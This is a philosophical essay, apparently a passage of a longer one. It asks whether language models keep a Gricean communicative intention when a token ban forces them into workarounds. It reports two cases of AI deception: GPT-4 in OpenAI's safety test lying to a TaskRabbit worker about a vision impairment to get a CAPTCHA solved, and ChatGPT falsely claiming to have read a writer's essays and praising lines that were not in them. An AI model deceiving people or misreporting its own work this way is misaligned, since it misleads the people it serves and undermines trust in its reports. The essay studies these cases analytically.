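Recording the features after the ban would not be enough, because once the model has written "wiring", that word can activate the features for "electrician" by itself. To separate the word's influence from that of the model's earlier state, the experimenter could stop the model after "an expert in", restore the original state at "is", and recompute what follows. If the model then wrote about accounts, the earlier state was still guiding its words after the ban had taken effect. If it still wrote about wiring, something other than that state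 must explain the choice.

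## Whether what persists is a communicative intention, and whose

If the experiment with "accountant" and "electrician" showed that a state formed before the ban kept guiding the model's words after it, the model would have a content plan. Whether it would also have a communicative intention depends on what such an intention is, and most philosophers who discuss this start from Paul Grice's work.

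### Grice's conditions

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two senses of "mean". Spots can mean measles, but only if the patient really has measles, and nobody means anything by them. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken, and the conductor means something by them. A workaround might have meaning only in the way that spots do. If a model answers the question about hands with "twp", a researcher may be able to infer that it gave "two" a high score, much as a doctor infers measles from spots.

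Grice developed his account of what speakers mean through counterexamples. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because the detective isn't supposed to notice the intention. Being open about the intention isn't enough either. Herod showed Salome the head of John the Baptist and presumably wanted her to see that he was informing her of the death, but the head would have convinced her even if she hadn't recognized his intention.

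Grice then compares a photograph of a man being too familiar with someone's wife with a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. A speaker must therefore intend to produce an effect "by means of the recognition of this intention". That recognition must also give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause a reaction. If a man blushed whenever he recognised a special grunt, Grice wouldn't say that the grunt meant anything.

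In a 1969 paper, *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions*, Grice stated the account as three conditions. A speaker means something by an utterance if, for some audience, the speaker intends:

1. the audience to respond in a particular way;
2. the audience to recognise that the speaker intends this;
3. the audience to respond on the basis of that recognition.

He also reconsidered what response a speaker intends a statement to produce. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 wants the examiner to think that the student believes it. The student is not trying to convince the examiner, who already has a view. The question about hands is like an exam question because anyone who asks it knows the answer.

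### What a rewording shows about the conditions

A rewording is evidence about content, so it is at most evidence about the intended response. If a model writes "2" in place of "two" because an internal state represents the number, it at least has something definite to convey. But representing a number is different from wanting someone to respond to it. A crossword solver who tries "pair" because "two" doesn't fit keeps the content and changes the word without telling anyone anything.

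In 1969 Grice allowed that an audience need not be present, since the writer of a notice or diary entry may have only a possible reader in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that what speakers can intend depends on what they can expect an audience to grasp. A speaker in Toronto can't use "boot" among Canadians to mean the storage space of a car, as a British speaker could at home, because Canadians will think of footwear. Similarly, "ojos" conveys eyes well only to someone who knows a little Spanish. An experimenter could therefore test whether a model aims at any reader by changing who the reader is. If models under a ban switched to Spanish just as often for readers who plainly couldn't follow it, that would count against an aim to be understood. Candussio and colleagues counted such switches in the Taboo experiment,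 but comparing readers would be a further step.

A silent ban provides almost no evidence about whether the model intends its intention to be recognised. Because the ban doesn't change the model's scores at the first step it affects, the model can't have chosen the replacement to make its intention easier to recognise. Any Gricean intention behind "2" was already behind the "two" that the software blocked, so the ban leaves the evidence for that intention unchanged.

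For a reader, recognizing an intention matters most with the least impressive substitutes. To make sense of "twp", a reader has to guess what the writer was trying to type, but "2" requires no such guess. That doesn't make the typo a communicative act, because Grice requires the speaker to intend the recognition, and a reader can guess at an intention that nobody had.

Someone might object that this demands more of models than of people. Grice thought that explicit plans to communicate were rare. We usually assume that speakers intend what their words normally convey, and we use context to settle doubtful cases. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want one for a bicycle. By these criteria, we would quickly credit a model that answers "2" with meaning two. But the criteria are for working out which intention a speaker has, and they assume that the speaker has some. Grice also warned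 that even an explicit plan is not conclusive, since a man may plan to throw a letter away and then take it to the post.

### Philosophers and linguists who deny models an intention

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, quote their definition of meaning as

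M ⊆ E × I

where each member of M pairs an expression from E with a communicative intent from I. Their best-known illustration is an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people who live on land. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, summarise the difficulty: however well the octopus uses the word "coconut", it couldn't pick one out if it had to.

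A workaround gives Bender and Koller no reason to change their minds. In their notation, it replaces one expression with another. The octopus in their thought experiment could learn from overheard conversations that two expressions are interchangeable without access to the intent paired with either, so Bender and Koller should expect a model to find good substitutes.

Other evidence is harder for them to explain. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that if intentions affect wording, a learner can pick up those effects from the wording alone. They imagine an octopus that has also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for 20 years, and see no reason it couldn't give a creative answer about fending off a bear with sticks. Kwon's probes of models' internal states recovered what users wanted, even in versions that had not yet had chat training. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal about other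 people's intentions from text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, on different grounds, for the more sweeping conclusion that models' outputs mean nothing. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that only the speaker's intention determines which. Suppose a speaker, Sita, says this because she thinks she sees an animal, while everyone around her can see a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must have fixed what she said. On their view, models lack such intentions, and readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

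They don't require the intention to be conscious or explicit. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to communicate a proposition if her thought of it explains what she says. This is close to the definition of a content plan, so they have more at stake in experiments on banned words than the other sceptics do. Workarounds can also test their claim that the wordings Sita can choose from all express the same proposition, while the tokens a model samples from do not.

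This compares whole human sentences with single tokens. "False ideas" means much the same as "misconceptions", but the token " false" does not. Comparing complete answers would be fairer. W, the chance that an output still expresses the same concept after a ban, measures how far a model's remaining answers agree. If W were high across many prompts, Hattiangadi and Schoubye should give up this part of their argument. The reply that humans have four hands supports their argument.

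They also argue that nothing in a model determines what its internal states are about, since a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text concerns. That is true of the vector the model looks up at the start, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, using the example of river banks and financial banks.

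An experimenter could ban an ambiguous word to check whether a model had settled on one meaning for it. The model would first write "A bat is stuck in the window" in a story that favours neither meaning of "bat". The experimenter would then ban "bat" and ask for the sentence again in many separate runs. If half the runs mentioned a flying mammal and half a piece of cricket equipment, the model had not settled on a meaning. If all the runs agreed, the model might still have decided only when asked. Grice noticed that when a philosopher has to explain an unclear passage in his own work, his answer may likewise be more like a decision than a memory.

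Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the view that models' words can refer to things. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy's only belief about the mathematician Peano is a false claim she read on an unreliable web page. She can still refer to him, because she got his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models also get their words from people who use them to refer to things. If reference requires an intention, they think a very slight one would be enough, such as a general intention to be part of a linguistic community.

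Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention can't determine which kind of bat someone means. They add the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen can ignore most workarounds, because their argument depends on where words come from, not on what persists in the model. Misspellings are a minor difficulty for them, because "photosinthesis", unlike "saucepan", has hardly any history of use in a community.

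### Two senses of intent, and goals within a task

Piantadosi and Hill think people use "intent" for two things. A model has semantic intent if its language comes from an internal representation of a meaning, and pragmatic intent if it produces a sentence to achieve something. They attribute semantic intent to models because models convert internal states into language, and they think models probably also plan implicitly.

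Good workarounds are slight evidence of semantic intent, and direct evidence of a content plan would be much stronger. Failed workarounds show that the definition of semantic intent should require words to match the internal representation of meaning they come from. If a ban causes a state that represents two to produce "four", the word comes from such a representation but gets the meaning wrong. Workarounds provide little evidence about intent in the pragmatic sense. A recipe that mentions a saucepan instead of a pot doesn't show what the model might achieve by mentioning either.

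On a more cautious view, a model can have something like a communicative intention for the duration of one task. People's intentions are fairly stable and fit together with their other aims, as when a lecturer makes one point to teach a whole subject. A chatbot, by contrast, may give accurate facts about birds when told to answer as a scientist, and say that birds are robots when told to answer as a conspiracy theorist. Within one task, however, a goal that a person gives a model can lead it to adopt smaller goals.

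OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes such a case. In a safety test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

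The reply comes closer to meeting Grice's conditions than any workaround does. It has a definite audience, the worker, and a belief that the worker would form by taking the reply as an attempt to explain. A lie can meet these conditions as well as a true statement can. Getting the puzzle solved would not be part of what the reply meant, because Grice counts only the primary intended effect.

A ban could make such a case more informative. Suppose the software blocked every phrase about poor eyesight and the model said instead that its screen was broken. The excuse would be new but serve the same purpose, so it should persuade someone who holds the cautious position more than a synonym for the old excuse would. It still wouldn't prove that an intention had persisted inside the model, because the model could still read its decision to make up an excuse in the text.

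### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Grindrod thinks a model's words can be meaningful even if the model intends nothing. He takes up Emma Borg's suggestion that speakers' intentions may have established the conventions of language without every later speaker needing such intentions. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly, from consumers, who rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod argues that models are consumers of all the names they use. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod explores a version without that requirement.

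Grindrod's other source is Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its history. On her account, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and the word has that function even when it fails to perform it. Grindrod applies this to language models by counting a word in an output as meaningful when its function is part of the reason it occurred there.

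Replacing a banned word with a synonym should not count against Grindrod's view, because neither theory needs anything to persist through a ban. A homophone is a bigger problem, as when GPT-4 produced "too" in place of "two". The word "too" has the function of adding something or marking an excess, and neither function explains the substitution. By the standard Grindrod takes from Millikan, this "too" is somewhat like a sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand, which is one of Grindrod's examples of words without meaning.

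Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also use human speech to argue that meaning is separate from intention. A doctor points at a room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that another patient has moved into the room or that his watch has stopped. The nurse gives the drug to the wrong patient at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, because what his sentence meant was different from what he had in mind.

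They deny that intentions even determine which word a speaker has produced. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, and the word is then "bat". On their account, the word depends on which entry the speech system selected from the mental lexicon, a person's store of words. A badly misspelled word can still be that word if it came from the right entry.

A person who means to type "two" but hits the wrong key and types "twp" has misspelled "two". A model that outputs "twp" has done the same only if something like a lexical entry for "two" was active and helped produce those letters, and nobody has looked for one in this case. If no such entry was involved, there would be little reason to call the output a misspelled "two" instead of the Welsh word "twp", which means stupid.

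Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, partly because training rewards particular texts rather than the communication of particular propositions. They imagine a flattering chatbot that begins with "Yes" even when it then contradicts the user. This chatbot keeps the word and changes the content, which is the reverse of a workaround. If models regularly kept the content when the words were banned, that would be some evidence against this doubt. It wouldn't affect their main conclusion, which is that the words have their ordinary meaning whether or not anyone intends it.

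### Intentions as the best explanation

Sahlgren and Carlsson follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats talk of intentions as a way to explain and predict behaviour, so they don't think there is a hidden ingredient to look for. We can predict what a piece of wood will do from its physical properties alone. Knowing what a chainsaw is for helps us predict what it will do, and with animals and people it is far easier to ask what they want. People who accept this view, known as interpretationism, attribute an intention to a model if doing so explains its behaviour better than simpler descriptions do.

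For an interpretationist, every workaround is relevant evidence. If a model is trying to say that people have two hands, we would expect it to write "2" or "a pair" when "two" is banned. We would have less reason to expect "twp", and very little to expect "four". The model's token scores predict the first replacement token much better, and at temperature zero they predict it perfectly. The first token after a silent ban is therefore about the weakest evidence that we need intentions to explain what a model writes.

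Describing a model's purpose is more useful for longer outputs. When a reasoning model without its usual words of self-correction rereads a problem and finds the sister's missing apples, "it is checking its answer" is a short and fairly accurate description, whereas a list of scores for one token doesn't predict the next three sentences. An interpretationist should become more willing to speak of purposes after seeing many such cases, and less willing after many garbled ones. But checking an answer doesn't require an audience, so these cases would support attributing some purpose to the model, though not necessarily a communicative one.

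Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. According to their Whole Hog thesis, which Stone and Stojnić discuss, ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. The argument relies heavily on the descriptions that people naturally give when they interact with chatbots. A clever workaround prompts another such description, so it adds little for someone already convinced by the earlier ones. Failures ought to matter more, although people make slips too. Stone and Stojnić object that the thesis doesn't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be, and without that explanation it is hard to say which failures would count against the thesis.

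### Whose intention it would be

If an intention persists through a ban, we still have to say whose it is. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that, with the models of 2021, the person operating the model usually supplies the intent. This works well when the model drafts something for the user. Suppose a tenant asks a model to tell her landlord that she will leave in May, and the model, banned from using the word "May", writes "the month after April". She wants the landlord to believe that she will leave then, and to believe it because he recognises that she is telling him. Her intention meets all of Grice's conditions and was never in the model, so the ban doesn't affect it.

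Attributing the intention to the user works less well when the model answers a question. A user who asks how many hands people have intends to get an answer, not to tell herself something. Sometimes what persists is even contrary to the user's wishes, as when AI Dungeon players banned "witch" and covens could still appear. OpenAI's engineers are no better candidates, since nobody at the company decided that a reply would contain "waffles". Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with a bank's form letters, whose designers decide what each letter will convey.

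A token ban doesn't change the trained network's weights, the numbers fixed by training. It changes only the sampled text and, through that text, the states the model computes afterwards. Whatever the weights store about hands is therefore still there whether the model writes "2" or "four". Because no token ban changes the weights, their survival can't be evidence that the network has a communicative intention. The same weights can also serve many conversations at once, with the model playing a bird scientist in one and a conspiracy theorist in another. They store something more like knowledge and habit than an intention to tell one particular reader something.

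A single conversation is a better candidate, because it has its own reader and its own text. With the same random draws, a conversation under a silent ban and one without it are identical until the software first blocks a token the model would have used. Any intention formed by then would be present in both. After that, the two texts differ, and an intention could fade or change. For example, once "four" is in the text, the model's later states may represent four.

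Random sampling raises a further problem. Suppose a model asked to name a fruit says "apple" in 60% of conversations and "pear" in 40%. Perhaps no choice of fruit existed before the software drew the word, and any intention to talk about apples began only once "apple" was in the text. In that case, there would have been no earlier intention to survive a ban on "apple".

The intention might instead belong to a character. Models write dialogue for witches and detectives, who have intentions as characters in novels do, and the helpful assistant in a chat may be another such character. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word, and it praised lines that were not in her work. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, so the reader with opinions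 existed only as a character in the text. For the same reason, if a model wrote "four" and later explained that it had meant two, the explanation would be weak evidence about what had happened inside the model.

A character's intentions also depend on the text, which makes it hard to define whether an intention survives a word ban. If the assistant portrayed in the text says that people have four hands, then that character is mistaken or joking. Unless the rest of the text suggests otherwise, there is no further fact about what the character was going to say before the software intervened.

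### What it takes for a message to survive

Someone who says a message survived a ban may be comparing the output with the model's internal state or with what the model would otherwise have written. The two comparisons can give different results. If the model internally represented the number two but wrote "four", the state survived and the message didn't, much as the doctor's thought about his patient didn't depend on what the nurse took from his words. If the model wrote "2" only because it was the next most likely token, with no plan behind it, the message survived even though there was no intention to preserve.

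To judge the message, an experimenter should compare the output with several answers to the same prompt without the ban. The "thrifty" example in the table is invented.

| Without the ban | With the ban | What the text now says | What a reader is likely to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 2 | the same | the same |
| thrifty | stingy | much the same about spending | criticism instead of praise |
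| two | twp | nothing definite in English | two, after some guessing |
| two | four | something different | four, unless the reader knows better |

Whether "stingy" preserves the message depends on the effect the speaker wanted. If a woman wants her friends to believe that her aunt spends very little, either word will do. If she also wants them to admire her aunt, "stingy" works against that. Nobody knows which effect a model aimed at, or whether it aimed at one, so an experimenter has to say in advance which parts of the message count. The experimenter also has to decide whether degrees of certainty count, such as the "appears" that DeepSeek dropped from one of Schmalbach's articles.

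A typo preserves a message only for readers who can decode it, and hands are a poor subject for testing this. Readers already know how many hands people have, so they could restore "two" from "twp", from a blank space, or even from "four". A better test would use a fact that readers can't know, such as the number of windows in an invented house. If people who read that the house has "twp" windows say that it has two, the output has conveyed the number to them. They could not have supplied the right number without some help from the text, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the readers supplied the meaning.

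"Four" fails this test because people who read that the house has four windows will believe it. The reply that humans have four hands keeps the subject, the grammar and the kind of answer the question called for, but it is false and no longer conveys what the model would have said without the ban.
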